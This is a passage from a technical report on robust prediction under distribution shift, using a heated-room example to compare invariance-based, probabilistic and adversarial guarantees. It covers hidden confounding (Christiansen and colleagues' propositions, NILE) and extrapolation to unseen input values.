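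A more general problem is that researchers can't distinguish exact cancellation from near-cancellation in finite samples. If the second training environment in the main example were (2, −0.9) instead of (2, −1), the slope of Y on X₂ would be 1.1 there and 1 in the first environment, so {X₂} would no longer be invariant. With 500 observations per environment, a test at the 5% level that compares the two slopes would detect the difference only about 20% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,140 observations per environment. The error under (2, 1) would be about as bad as before, because the later intervention is large even though the visible difference in training is small.

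Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common near-cancellation is. They studied strong faithfulness, an assumption often used in finite-sample results. It requires every partial correlation (the correlation of two variables after adjusting for others) to be either exactly zero for structural reasons or larger in absolute value than some threshold λ. Exact violations lie on surfaces with no volume, but near-violations fill a layer around each surface, and a graph with many variables has many such surfaces. They found that the total volume can be "surprisingly large" and that the assumption may be quite restrictive even with three variables.

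In the main example, if a and b are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the correlation between X₂ and X₃ is smaller than 0.1 in about 8% of cases. This figure is for one pair of variables, with no adjustment for any others. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% power takes roughly 780 observations.

*Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) studies a weaker assumption, k-triangle-faithfulness, and bounds how often it fails, for comparison with strong faithfulness. The measure-zero argument is sound when data are unlimited and nobody has tuned the parameters, but it offers little assurance with only a few hundred observations from each environment.

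### Interventions drawn from one distribution

Parulekar and colleagues seek a guarantee for most future interventions instead of all of them. They assume that the training interventions and the future intervention are independent draws from the same distribution, so a cancellation that held in every training environment may usually hold in future ones too. The distribution can be arbitrary and unknown, but the target's mechanism has to stay fixed. They then ask how many training environments it takes before a relation that held in all of them will hold in most new ones.

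Suppose a single predictor is chosen in advance, and each intervention drawn has a 1% chance of breaking it. The probability that none of ten independent draws breaks it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. It takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it break at least once. Conversely, if a predictor has held in all ten draws, we can say with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than 26% of future draws.

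Choosing the predictor after seeing the data requires more training environments, because one of many bad candidates may pass by luck. With ten inputs there are 1,024 subsets. If each subset comes with coefficients fixed in advance, 988 drawn training environments are enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that every candidate that fails in 1% or more of future environments fails in at least one of them. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

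Representations with adjustable weights form an infinite family, so Parulekar and colleagues use the VC dimension, a standard substitute for counting in learning theory. A family of yes-or-no classifiers shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. The number of examples needed for learning grows in proportion to this dimension.

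The points here are environments, each labeled by whether a representation is invariant in it. Invariance is normally a comparison between environments, so Parulekar and colleagues fix the output layer, as the practical version of IRM does, to define invariance in a single environment. A representation is then approximately invariant in an environment if the gradient of the squared error with respect to the output layer has a length of at most ε there. Each representation therefore classifies environments, and one that is approximately invariant in all training environments is a classifier that fits its training examples perfectly.

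The rest of the proof bounds the VC dimension by counting terms. Parulekar and colleagues consider representations that give each of the n inputs its own weight. The gradient is then quadratic in the weights, so its squared length is a sum of products of up to four weights, with coefficients that depend on the environment. There are at most (n + 1)⁴ such products. Testing whether the squared length is below a threshold is therefore a linear test in at most (n + 1)⁴ dimensions, and the VC dimension of linear tests is about the number of dimensions.

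It follows that, with enough training environments, a representation that is approximately invariant in all of them is also approximately invariant in a new environment with probability at least 1 − δ. The number needed is of order n⁴/δ, plus a smaller term for the chance of an unlucky training sample. This result does not require faithfulness. It also requires no condition on how the environments differ, whereas IRM's own theorem for linear models does.

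The theorem as printed puts all the passing representations inside a single probability, which implies that a new environment would usually preserve all of them at once. The proof supports only the weaker reading given here, in which each passing representation has its own failure rate of at most δ, but that is enough for someone who will use one predictor.

With ten inputs and δ = 1%, n⁴/δ is a million environments before any constant factor. If all interventions set the values of the same k variables, the order falls to k⁴/δ, which is 8,100 for three variables. If the interventions change the coefficients of k variables, each with at most d parents, the order is d⁴ᵏ/δ. Estimating the gradient in each environment also takes on the order of n³/ε² observations, up to logarithmic factors.

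These are worst-case bounds, and a simulation by Parulekar and colleagues did well with far fewer environments than the bounds require. They used a linear model with seven variables and intervened on three of them. They drew between 3 and 20 training interventions, with 200,000 observations from each. They then collected all the input subsets that looked approximately invariant and tested them on 100 new interventions. Most of the subsets stayed approximately invariant in a large share of the new environments, while the ERM solution almost never did. The share was lower when the new interventions came from a different distribution, which flipped the signs of coefficients at random.

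### What a guarantee over random draws leaves out

Rare interventions are the most obvious gap. Parulekar and colleagues illustrate it with a chain of variables that starts at the value 1. Each later variable either copies the one before it or, with probability 1/2, is reset to 0, and the target depends on the last variable. With ten links, the 1 reaches the last variable only if none of the ten resets occurs, which has a probability of 1/1,024. In every other environment the last variable is 0, so the first variable seems unrelated to the target and appears invariant. A 95% chance of seeing the exception requires about 3,070 sampled environments, and each added link doubles that number. The probabilistic guarantee allows this failure, since a predictor that fails in one environment out of 1,024 meets any target for δ above 0.1%.

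Whether that is acceptable depends on how large the errors are when the predictor fails, which δ doesn't limit. In the first version of the heated room, setting the thermometer to one million gave the regression a squared error of about 8 × 10¹¹. If this happens in 1% of environments, the average squared error is about 8 × 10⁹, even if the predictor works in the other 99%. A worst-case guarantee over all interventions on the inputs would have excluded this predictor.

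The theorem also shows that invariance carries over, but not that accuracy does. The gradient can stay near zero while the error changes, as it did when the heater's error was 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A representation that always outputs zero has zero gradient, so it passes the invariance test in every environment.

The guarantee depends mainly on the assumption that future interventions come from the same distribution, which is often hard to interpret. The ten countries in Bühlmann's example are not a random sample of countries, and a new country's hospitals may differ because of a policy that did not exist when the data were collected. Parulekar and colleagues mention one setting where the draws are random, in which a researcher splits a single observational dataset into artificial environments using a rule based on the inputs. The guarantee then covers further splits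 of the same data, which is much less than most people want from robustness.

### Guarantees about error instead of invariance

If training and future environments come from the same distribution, a learner can also aim directly for low error, without seeking invariance. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) take this approach to classification with two labels in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (domains are environments). They assume only that some classifier in a given class has error below a threshold, say 25%, in every environment. The learner must find a classifier whose error is below a slightly higher threshold, say 30%, in all but a small fraction of future environments.

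The number of environments needed depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is defined for an error threshold τ and a margin α. A class of classifiers shatters a set of environments if, for every way of dividing the set in two, some classifier in the class has an error below τ − α in each environment of the first part and above τ in each environment of the second. The dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, a dimension of two requires two hospitals for which the class contains a classifier that works well in both, one that works badly in both, one that works well only in the first and one that works well only in the second.

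With m training environments and dimension D, Dwork and colleagues prove that the fraction of future environments in which the learned classifier's error exceeds the threshold is at most of order D log²(m)/m, plus a term for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. This bound holds for a learner that chooses the classifier with the smallest worst-case error across the training environments. They also prove a lower bound of order D/m for a slightly enlarged family of environments and a slightly stricter threshold. The two bounds match up to the logarithmic factor, so the number of training environments required grows roughly in proportion to D.

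They also show that for a class with VC dimension d, the domain shattering dimension is at most of order d log(1/α), and that in some cases it is that large. So any class that can be learned from enough examples in one environment can also be learned from enough environments.

ERM does not have this guarantee, as their small example shows. One classifier has an error of 30% in every environment. Another has an error of 0% in half of the environments and 50% in the other half. ERM chooses the second because its average error is lower, at 25%, but that classifier does no better than chance in half of the environments.

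If the environments are random draws from a fixed source, it is enough to pick the classifier with the best worst-case performance across enough of them. This result doesn't rely on causes or invariance, which weakens the case for invariance in this setting and suggests that invariance is mainly useful for interventions that the training distribution doesn't produce. The result also means that the learner can use the thermometer if disturbances are rare enough.

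*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) lets the predictor return several labels at once, such as two possible diagnoses. A predictor succeeds in an environment if, for every label, it includes that label in at least a required fraction of the cases where the label is correct. A predictor that lists every label would always succeed, so the paper also aims to keep the sets small.

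Their main theoretical result is that, without restrictions on the environments, no number of training environments guarantees that success rates in training are close to future success rates for all predictors and all distributions over environments. This holds for predictors that decide about each label with a linear rule on two or more inputs. They define shattering by success or failure in whole environments, and these predictors can shatter sets of environments of any size, so their VC dimension is infinite. With a single input, such predictors can shatter at most twice as many environments as there are labels.

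This is compatible with Dwork and colleagues' result, even though linear classifiers have a finite VC dimension in the ordinary sense, because the definitions differ. Dwork and colleagues require a margin between success and failure, and their bound grows without limit as the margin shrinks to zero. Tsibulsky and colleagues use a single cut-off, so a tiny change in the miss rate can turn success into failure.

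A finite number of training environments can be enough if the environments are restricted. Suppose that the inputs are Gaussian given each label, and that between environments their means can change freely but their covariance matrix can change only by a scale factor. For L labels and n inputs, Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that on the order of L²(n + log(L/δ))/ε² environments are enough to ensure that, with probability 1 − δ, any linear predictor that succeeds in all of them fails in at most a fraction ε of future environments. For two labels, ten inputs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 5,500 environments, ignoring constant factors.

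Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, restrict the environments in another way and state that generalisation without any restriction is infeasible. They require each environment's distribution of representations to stay within a bounded distance of the average distribution over all environments, and derive an error bound that depends on this distance and the geometry of the representation space. The bound is on the average error over environments and, as Dwork and colleagues remark, an average error of 25% can come from a predictor that is always right in three quarters of the environments and always wrong in the rest.

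### When an adversary chooses the environments

*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) drops the assumption of random draws. An adversary may choose both the training environments and the future one, with no assumed relation between them. The motivating example is a diagnostic tool trained on data from large research hospitals and then used in rural areas that have no data of their own.

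An absolute guarantee is impossible here. If all the training hospitals have identical patients and the rural population is very different, the training data provide little information about that population. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu therefore set a relative standard. They consider all classifiers in the class whose error is at most β in every training environment, and require the learner's error in the new environment to be no higher than that of the worst of these classifiers there, plus a small allowance.

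The standard adjusts to how informative the training environments are, and it guarantees nothing when they are uninformative. In the heated room, if nobody disturbed the thermometer in training, the training data do not rule out predicting with the average of heater and thermometer. When the thermometer is stuck at 10, that predictor's squared error is 26.25, so a learner with an error that large still meets the standard.

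Their lower bounds concern the number of labelled examples, whereas the earlier results concern the number of environments. For k training environments and a class of VC dimension d, suppose that some classifier has an error of at most α in every environment, with α below β. The total number of examples needed in the worst case is then of order k(d + log(1/δ))β/(β − α)², up to logarithmic factors. This grows with the product of k and d, whereas the number of examples needed to find a classifier that performs well in the k training environments themselves grows only with k + d.

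The proof constructs a case in which the learner needs data from every environment. There are kM + 1 candidate classifiers, and each of the k environments rules out a different group of M by giving them an error slightly above β. This leaves one candidate, which makes no errors in the new environment, while each of the others is wrong half the time there. A learner that takes too little data from one environment cannot tell this candidate from the group that the environment would have ruled out.

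Far fewer examples are needed if the standard also allows classifiers to fail in a small fraction γ of the training environments. The number is then of order (d + log(1/δ))β/(γ(β − α)²), again up to logarithmic factors, and no longer depends on k. This relaxed standard suits a collection of hospitals in which a few have unreliable records, but it is a poor fit for the thermometer problem. With 20 training environments and γ = 5%, a predictor could meet the standard despite failing in the only environment where someone disturbed the thermometer.

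Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu also apply the relaxed standard to environments drawn at random. Every classifier that meets the standard fails in at most a fraction γ of future environments, plus terms that shrink as the number of training environments grows. This approach needs fewer labelled examples than the method in the 2025 paper, but the number of training environments must still grow with the domain shattering dimension.

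Collecting a few labelled cases from the new environment doesn't remove the worst-case lower bound on training examples either. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for an allowance of ε, the bound persists, up to constant factors, until the new sample has on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² cases, which is already enough to learn from the new environment alone.

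## A hidden common cause whose influence changes

In the counterexamples so far, no unobserved variable influences both an input and the target. With a hidden common cause, a predictor can fail under a new intervention even if the training data determine the target's structural function exactly.

Suppose that the heated room has visitors, and nobody counts them. They warm the room, and the staff turn the heater up when more of them come. Let H be the number of visitors, X the heater's output and Y the temperature, each as a deviation from its usual value. A is a timer setting that differs between environments:

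H = σe
X = γA + N_X + H/σ
Y = βX + N_Y + H/σ

The terms e, N_X and N_Y are independent and have mean 0. Christiansen and colleagues use these equations, without the story, in an impossibility result (Proposition 4.2). In the numerical examples below, β and γ are 1 and all three terms are Gaussian with variance 1.

The positive number σ determines how much the number of visitors varies and how much each visitor matters. If σ = 1, the number has a standard deviation of one visitor, and each visitor adds one degree. If σ = 10, the standard deviation is ten visitors, and each adds a tenth of a degree. Since H/σ is simply e, the other two equations become

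X = γA + N_X + e
Y = βX + N_Y + e

and σ has disappeared. The joint distribution of X, Y and A is therefore the same for every σ. Environments that differ only in the timer setting can never reveal σ, however many of them there are.

### What is invariant in training

The causal predictor is βX, and its error in every environment is N_Y + e, which has variance 2. This invariance differs from the kinds that ICP and IRM look for, because the error is correlated with X. At A = 0 the mean of Y given X is 1.5X, while at A = 3 it is 1.5X − 1.5. ICP would therefore reject {X}, even though X is the only observed parent of Y.

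*Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) calls a predictor f invariant if the residual Y − f(X) has the same distribution in every environment, whether or not it is independent of X. Among linear predictors bX, only the causal one is invariant here, because the mean of Y − bX is (β − b)γA, which changes with A unless b = β.

Two environments are enough to find the causal slope. Moving the timer from 0 to 3 raises both the average heater output and the average temperature by 3, so the slope is β = 3/3 = 1. Economists call this method instrumental variables, with A as the instrument. It works because A affects the temperature only through the heater and is independent of the number of visitors.

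### A heater that follows the visitors

Now the building installs a controller that counts the visitors and sets the heater's output to i units per visitor, so X = iH = iσe. The equation for the temperature stays as it was. The prediction bX then has the error

Y − bX = ((β − b)iσ + 1)e + N_Y.

Its mean square is the variance of N_Y, which no predictor can avoid, plus an excess of ((β − b)iσ + 1)² times the variance of e. The excess is zero at b = β + 1/(iσ). With this slope, the prediction includes exactly the warmth that the visitors add, because the heater's output now reveals how many there are. But the right slope depends on σ. With i = 1, the excess errors are:

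| Slope b | σ = 1 | σ = 10 | σ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (causal) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.81 | 0 | 81 |
| 1.5 (least squares within a training environment) | 0.25 | 16 | 2,401 |
| 2 | 0 | 81 | 9,801 |

A slope of 2 is perfect if σ = 1 and very poor if σ = 10, yet the training data are identical in the two cases. The causal slope has an excess of 1 whatever the value of σ, so it is never disastrous, but for any given σ some other slope does better. Knowing that σ lies between 1 and 10 helps a little, because a slope of about 1.18 then keeps the excess at or below 0.67.

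σ is only the unit for a variable that nobody sees, so σ = 10 with i = 1 gives the same data as σ = 1 with i = 10. The missing information is how strongly the heater will follow the warmth that visitors bring. Knowing that the controller adds one unit per visitor isn't enough to work this out, because nobody knows how much warmth one visitor brings.

(Readers who check the original should rely on the proof. The informal explanation after the proposition drops a factor of σ and the noise in Y, and Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, repeats the slip.)

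### Distribution generalisation

The proposition is about the property, introduced earlier, that Christiansen and colleagues call distribution generalisation. In symbols, a training distribution P and a class of candidate models admit generalisation to an intervention class I if, for every ε > 0, there is a function f* such that every candidate model M that produces P satisfies

sup E[(Y − f*(X))²] − inf sup E[(Y − f(X))²] ≤ ε,

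where both expectations refer to M after intervention i, each supremum runs over the interventions i in I, and the infimum runs over all allowed functions f. The function f* may depend on ε but not on M.

Proposition 4.2 takes I to be any non-empty compact set of positive values of i, for example the single value 1. No slope meets the definition, for two reasons:

- The causal slope is too far from the best in every model. If u is the largest value in I, the slope β + 1/(uσ) has an excess of (1 − i/u)² times the variance of e, which is below the causal slope's excess for every i in I. The gap in worst-case error does not shrink as σ changes, so a small enough ε rules the causal slope out.
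- Any other slope is arbitrarily bad in some model, because its excess grows without limit as σ increases.

The causal slope is identifiable throughout, provided that γ is not zero, but the data don't determine what influence the hidden variable will have under the new intervention. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that predict age, calling an invariant set of features necessary but not sufficient under hidden confounding.

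"Necessary" is too strong for this example, though. Someone who knew that σ = 1 and that the controller was coming should use a slope of 2, which is not invariant in training.

The compactness of I also matters. If i could be arbitrarily large, every slope except the causal slope β would have unbounded worst-case error in every model, so β would be the best choice in all of them and generalisation would hold. A larger intervention class can therefore make generalisation easier, because the definition compares a predictor's worst-case error with the lowest achievable one, and a larger class raises the latter.

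### Interventions that cut the hidden influence

Christiansen and colleagues restore the guarantee by restricting how X may depend on H after an intervention. Confounding is the association that a hidden common cause creates, and an intervention is *confounding-removing* if it makes X independent of H. Setting the heater by rolling dice would do this.

To see why it helps, write f for the causal function, ξ = Y − f(X) for its error and g for a rival predictor. Then

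E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))].

Another predictor can have a lower error than the causal predictor only if the last term is negative, which requires X to carry information about ξ. If X is independent of H, it carries no information about ξ and the term is zero. In the room example, if the dice give X a variance of v, a predictor with slope b has an error of 2 + (1 − b)²v, which is lowest at b = 1.

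If the class contains at least one confounding-removing intervention, the causal predictor is optimal in the worst case (Proposition 3.1). Its error is E[ξ²] under every intervention on X, because these interventions don't change the distribution of ξ. Every other predictor has an error of at least E[ξ²] under the confounding-removing intervention, so its worst-case error can't be lower.

Adding the dice to the class that contains only X = H would therefore restore generalisation, but only by raising the lowest achievable worst-case error from 1 to 2. The causal slope still has an error of 2 when the heater follows the visitors, while someone who knew σ could achieve 1.

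### Interventions that preserve the hidden influence

An intervention is *confounding-preserving* if H enters the new equation for X only through the same term as before. In the room example, this term is N_X + e. The intervention can add a constant to the term, double it or combine it with fresh noise. It cannot double only the visitors' part or replace the term with H itself.

Under these interventions the causal predictor may not be optimal, but the training data still determine what will happen. If the causal function is identifiable, researchers can compute Y − βX, which equals N_Y + e. They can also compute X − γA, which equals N_X + e, because γ is the effect of the timer on the heater. They then know the joint distribution of these two hidden terms. The new X is a known function of A, the second term and independent noise, and the new Y is βX plus the first term. All observationally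 equivalent models therefore give the same new distribution of X and Y, and researchers can calculate the best predictor for the class without learning σ.

Under Proposition 4.3, generalisation holds if the causal function is identifiable at all observed input values, the interventions keep X within the observed range, and the intervention class either contains only confounding-preserving interventions or includes at least one that removes confounding. Generalising to interventions that push X beyond that range requires further assumptions about the shape of the function.

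The thermometer that nobody disturbed in training fits into the same framework. Its reading, X₂ = X₁ + N_Y + N₂, shares the noise term N_Y with the temperature, so N_Y is a hidden common cause. A badly fitted scale preserves the confounding and a reading stuck at 10 removes it, so both interventions are permitted. The guarantee failed there because the data fitted X₁ and (X₁ + X₂)/2 equally well, which left the causal function unidentifiable. In the visitors example, the causal function is identifiable, but the guarantee fails because the intervention is not of a permitted kind.

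### When the causal function is not identifiable

In nonlinear models, identifiability can fail even with a single input and a timer that works as an instrument. Gnecco and colleagues give an example in which X = A + V and Y = V + U, where U and V are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. X has no effect on Y, so the causal predictor is always 0, with an error of 2/3.

Suppose there are two training environments, A = −1 and A = 1. X is negative in the first and positive in the second, so its sign identifies the environment. The predictor that returns X + 1 for negative inputs and X − 1 for positive ones recovers V exactly. Its residual is U in both environments, so it passes the invariance test, and its error is only 1/3. A model with this predictor as the structural function and no hidden common cause fits the training data perfectly.

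Gnecco and colleagues then set A to 3, which takes X outside the observed range. The predictor also fails within that range. At A = 0, X lies between −1 and 1, where there was plenty of training data, but the prediction of V is always off by 1 and the error rises to 4/3. The causal predictor's error stays at 2/3.

The two environments share no range of input values, so Y can't be compared between them at the same X. Gnecco and colleagues prove that their robust predictor can be identified from a finite number of environments if the input distributions overlap for enough pairs of environments and the mean of the hidden error in Y is linear in the hidden part of X. The example meets the linearity condition but not the overlap condition.

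### Why not always use the causal predictor?

The causal slope is less accurate than the least-squares slope when interventions are mild, even though its excess never rose above 1 in the room. At A = 0, where there is no intervention, the causal slope has an error of 2, while the least-squares slope of 1.5 has an error of 1.5.

By Proposition 3.3, if another predictor's worst-case error is no higher than the causal predictor's, then under every intervention in the class, the mean squared difference between their predictions is at most four times the variance of ξ. In the room example, this bound is 8. To prove the proposition, let D be the mean squared difference and V the variance of ξ. The other predictor's error is at least (√D − √V)², which exceeds V, the causal predictor's error, when D exceeds 4V.

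Even with this bound, the loss of accuracy can be large in relative terms. If N_Y were zero and the heater followed the visitors, the right slope would predict the temperature perfectly, while the causal slope would still have an error of 1.

A predictor tuned to a particular class of interventions can recover some of the lost accuracy. Suppose the timer stays at 0 and someone may add a constant c between 0 and 1 to the heater's output. Among predictions of the form bX, b = 4/3 has the lowest worst-case error, about 1.67. For linear models, anchor regression calculates such compromises for shifts of limited strength.

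The tuned slope beats the causal slope for shifts up to 2, twice the expected size. But at a shift of 10, its error is 12.7, while the causal slope's is still 2. The tuned slope also does badly if the intervention is of a different kind than expected. When the heater follows the visitors and σ = 10, its error is 6.4.

This is the trade-off in Proposition 3.4, described earlier. The tuned predictor is protected only against interventions in the class it was tuned for, whereas the causal predictor has the same error under every intervention on X. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that departing from the causal function makes sense when there is reason to believe the test interventions don't go far beyond the specified class. That seems right, but the invariance of the training data can't provide that reason.

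### Using other clues about the hidden cause

A predictor can also gain accuracy from an input that carries information about the hidden cause. Suppose the room has a carbon dioxide meter with reading W = e + N_W, where N_W has variance 1. The meter has no effect on the temperature, but it indicates how much warmth the visitors add. The predictor X + W/2 has an error of 1.5, compared with 2 for X alone, however far anyone moves the heater. The error is still 1.5 when the heater follows the visitors, whatever σ is. But the predictor relies on nobody disturbing the meter, the same weakness the thermometer had.

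Gnecco and colleagues generalise this idea. Their boosted control function adds to the structural function the part of the hidden error that can be predicted from combinations of inputs that the environments do not shift. They prove that it has the lowest possible worst-case error if the shifts can be strong enough to hide any other information about the error, the structural function extrapolates in a known way, and the hidden terms keep their joint distribution. The last condition fails for a controller that counts visitors.

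In simulations with ten inputs, the boosted control function was estimated from 1,000 observations and then tested under shifts up to ten times as strong as in training. It had a lower error than the true structural function, even though the latter was known exactly. The advantage shrank as the shifts affected more directions of the input space, and in theory it disappears when they affect every direction. When the shifts affected many directions but did not change after training, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicted the target directly from the inputs did better than the boosted control function.

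Other methods allow for hidden common causes but make different assumptions about the future. The guarantee in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) covers changes in the distribution of X that leave the distribution of Y given X unchanged. The controller violates this condition because it changes the slope of Y on X from 1.5 to 1 + 1/(iσ).

Several methods use proxies, measured variables that carry information about the hidden one, as the carbon dioxide meter does. According to *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026), earlier work of this kind assumes completeness, roughly meaning that the proxies respond to every way the hidden variable can vary. The paper gives conditions under which the robust predictor is identifiable even when the proxies don't satisfy this assumption.

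In the room, heater readings taken after the change would be enough to find the best slope, with no new temperature measurements. The training data determine the variance of e, because it equals the covariance of N_X + e and N_Y + e. If the heater's output now has a variance of 100, then iσ = 10 and the best slope is 1.1. But this calculation requires knowing that the output now depends only on the visitors. If dice set the output instead, with the same variance, the best slope would be 1.

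## Input values and combinations never seen in training

A researcher may know the causal function exactly at every input value seen in training and still know nothing about it at other values. If a new intervention moves the inputs to values not seen in training, a predictor can fail even if the target's mechanism stays fixed and there is no hidden common cause.

Suppose the heater's output X stays between −1 and 1 in every training environment, and that Y = X + N_Y in this range. In model M, the same equation holds for all X. In model M′, the room also has a vent that opens automatically when X exceeds 1, and then Y = X − c(X − 1) + N_Y. The vent never opens during training, so the two models produce the same training data.

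The curves of temperature against heater output for M and M′ coincide from −1 to 1 and separate above 1. From their shared point at 1, the curve for M′ can rise or fall as steeply as one likes. At X = 2, the average temperature is 2 in M and 2 − c in M′. Any single prediction is off by at least |c|/2 in one of them, so its excess squared error there is at least c²/4. Since c can be any number, this minimum error can be arbitrarily large.

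Proposition 4.7 of Christiansen and colleagues generalizes this. Suppose the causal function may be any continuous function, and the interventions reach a region of input values that never occurred in training. Then for every predictor and every number c, there is a model with the same training distribution under which the predictor's worst-case error exceeds the best achievable by at least c. This holds even for interventions that remove or preserve confounding, the favourable kinds in the previous section.

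The causal predictor does not help here, because its values outside the range of the training data are unknown. Gaps within that range cause the same problem. If the heater ran only at −1 and 1 during training, an output of 0 is a new value.

The heat pump from the start of the report can also be treated as a case of an unseen input value. If the researcher records its switch as an input S, with Y = S·X + N and S = 1 throughout training, then turning the switch to −1 moves an input to an unseen value instead of changing the target's mechanism. Ruling out changes to the target's mechanism is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because whether something counts as such a change depends on which variables the researcher included.

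### An environment with an unknown effect on the inputs

In Proposition 4.9, the relation between X and Y is linear, and the uncertainty is in how the intervention affects X. In the example of the room with uncounted visitors, Y = X + N_Y + e. The heater's output is now X = g(A) + N_X + e, where A is the timer setting and g can be any continuous function. In training, g(A) = A at every setting from 0 to 3. Someone then sets the timer to 5, where the training data don't determine g.

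The slope of Y on X is known to be 1 at all heater outputs, but g(5) is unknown. A prediction bX has an error of (b − 1)²(g(5)² + 2) − 2(b − 1) + 2, which gives these results:

| g(5) | Best slope | Error of the best slope | Error of the causal slope, 1 | Error of slope 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.037 | 1.96 | 2 | 7.75 |
| 50 | 1.0004 | 2.00 | 2 | 626.5 |

Every slope except 1 becomes arbitrarily bad as g(5) grows. The causal slope is never optimal, so generalisation in the strict sense fails. In practice, Proposition 4.9 is much less worrying than Proposition 4.7, because the causal slope is at most 0.5 worse than the best slope in this room. It also depends on the hidden common cause, without which the causal slope would be optimal for any g.

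The guarantee holds again if the training data determine g at every setting that the interventions use (Proposition 4.8). If g is continuous, the data determine it at every setting within the training support. At new settings, g must be restricted further, for example to a linear function, which two settings would determine. Taking heater readings at setting 5 would also determine g(5). Christiansen and colleagues use Proposition 4.9 to argue that anchor regression, the method for shifts of limited strength, extends to nonlinear models only under strong assumptions.

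Often A is just a label, such as the name of a hospital. Assumptions of continuity or linearity in A then don't apply, because names have no numerical values from which to extrapolate. If a model is trained on ten hospitals, an eleventh may have patients whose inputs lie outside the range seen in training. Proposition 4.7 then applies, and even the causal predictor can fail. If the new patients resemble those already seen, the causal function learned from the first ten hospitals still applies. The new hospital's inputs can show which case holds, even without diagnoses.

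### Functions fixed by their values on the observed range

To predict beyond the observed range, a researcher has to restrict the function. Christiansen and colleagues assume that any two candidate functions that agree on the observed range agree everywhere. If the causal function is also identifiable on that range, then the earlier guarantee for interventions that preserve or remove confounding extends to those that push the inputs beyond that range (Proposition 4.4). Such interventions may produce distributions arbitrarily far from the training distribution by any of the usual measures.

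Polynomials of a fixed degree satisfy the assumption, and so do other weighted sums of known functions if the functions are linearly independent on the observed range. For example, a quadratic's values at three points determine the whole curve. The assumption excludes the vent because no polynomial can follow a straight line up to X = 1 and then bend.

With finite data, however, this protection can be weak. Two straight lines that differ by at most 0.01 between −1 and 1 differ by at most 0.05 at X = 5. Two cubics that are equally close on that interval can differ by as much as 4.85 at X = 5, and two polynomials of degree five by as much as 475. With a flexible class, small estimation errors can therefore make the extrapolation useless, even if the class determines the function in theory.

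The assumption also holds for the class of smooth functions that continue in a straight line beyond the observed range, matching the value and slope at its edge. Christiansen and colleagues use this class in their proposed method, NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator), which fits a smooth curve between the smallest and largest observed inputs and extends it linearly at both ends.

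To deal with hidden common causes, NILE uses a variable A as an instrument, as in the timer example. It minimises the sum of the squared error, a penalty on the part of the error that A can predict, and a penalty on curvature. It sets the weight on the first penalty to the smallest value at which a test no longer detects a relation between A and the remaining errors.

Christiansen and colleagues tested NILE on 100 simulated models at each setting, with 200 observations per model. Interventions fixed X at values up to 2 in either direction, while X had a standard deviation of about 0.58 in training. They compared NILE with a least-squares curve that also extends linearly, and with NPREGIV, an instrumental-variables method that doesn't assume a shape for the function:

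- Without a hidden common cause, NILE was indistinguishable from least squares. The average weight on its instrument penalty was only 0.015.
- With stronger confounding, least squares became increasingly biased, and NILE's average weight rose to 2.4 and then 5.1.
- NPREGIV was slightly more accurate than NILE within the observed range, but did worse under strong interventions.
- When the instrument had no influence on X, NILE gave the same results as least squares. Its advantage under strong interventions appeared as the instrument became stronger.

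Every simulated function extended linearly, so the experiment measures how much the assumption helps when it is correct. It doesn't test whether a real function continues in a straight line. If a vent opens just past the edge of the training range, NILE's prediction will be wrong, and the error will be larger for a stronger vent.

### A bound on the slope

A weaker assumption is that the function's slope never exceeds some number K in absolute value. This allows only approximate generalisation. Two functions that agree at the edge of the observed range can differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ beyond it, because one can rise at the maximum rate while the other falls.

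Therefore, if all the interventions remove confounding, a predictor that satisfies the slope bound and equals the causal function on the observed range has an excess worst-case error of at most 4δ²K² (Proposition 4.5). For K = 2, this bound is 4 at δ = 0.5 and 400 at δ = 5. If only some of the interventions remove confounding, the bound increases by 4δK√V, where V is the variance of the causal predictor's error. With V = 2, as in the room with visitors, the bounds become about 9.7 and 457. Proposition 4.6 gives a similar bound, with larger constants, for interventions that preserve confounding.

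Christiansen and colleagues leave open how tight these bounds are. For one input and interventions that remove confounding, choosing a better predictor improves the first bound. A prediction that stays flat beyond the edge is off by at most Kδ, so its excess is at most K²δ², or 1 and 100 in the two cases above. A straight-line extension can be off by 2Kδ if the curve is at its maximum slope when it reaches the edge. Flat extrapolation therefore suits someone who trusts only the slope bound, while a straight line makes sense for someone who trusts linearity.

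The observed slopes don't determine K. In the vent example, the slope is exactly 1 throughout training but can be anything afterwards. A usable value of K has to come from other knowledge, such as how fast heat can leave the room.

### Familiar values in a new combination

An input can be new even when each of its components has taken familiar values. Let A₁ = 1 if the heater is on and A₂ = 1 if the window is closed, with 0 otherwise. Suppose that with the window open the heater adds one degree, and that with the heater off closing the window also adds one degree. Two possible equations for the average temperature, relative to the room with the heater off and the window open, are

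Y = A₁ + A₂
Y = A₁ + A₂ + A₁A₂.

The two functions agree whenever at least one variable is 0. With the heater on and the window closed, the first gives 2 and the second gives 3, perhaps because a closed window keeps in the heater's warmth. Experiments that change one variable at a time from 0 can't distinguish the two functions, even though these experiments cover both values of each variable. The interaction could have any other coefficient, so the error has no upper limit without a further assumption.

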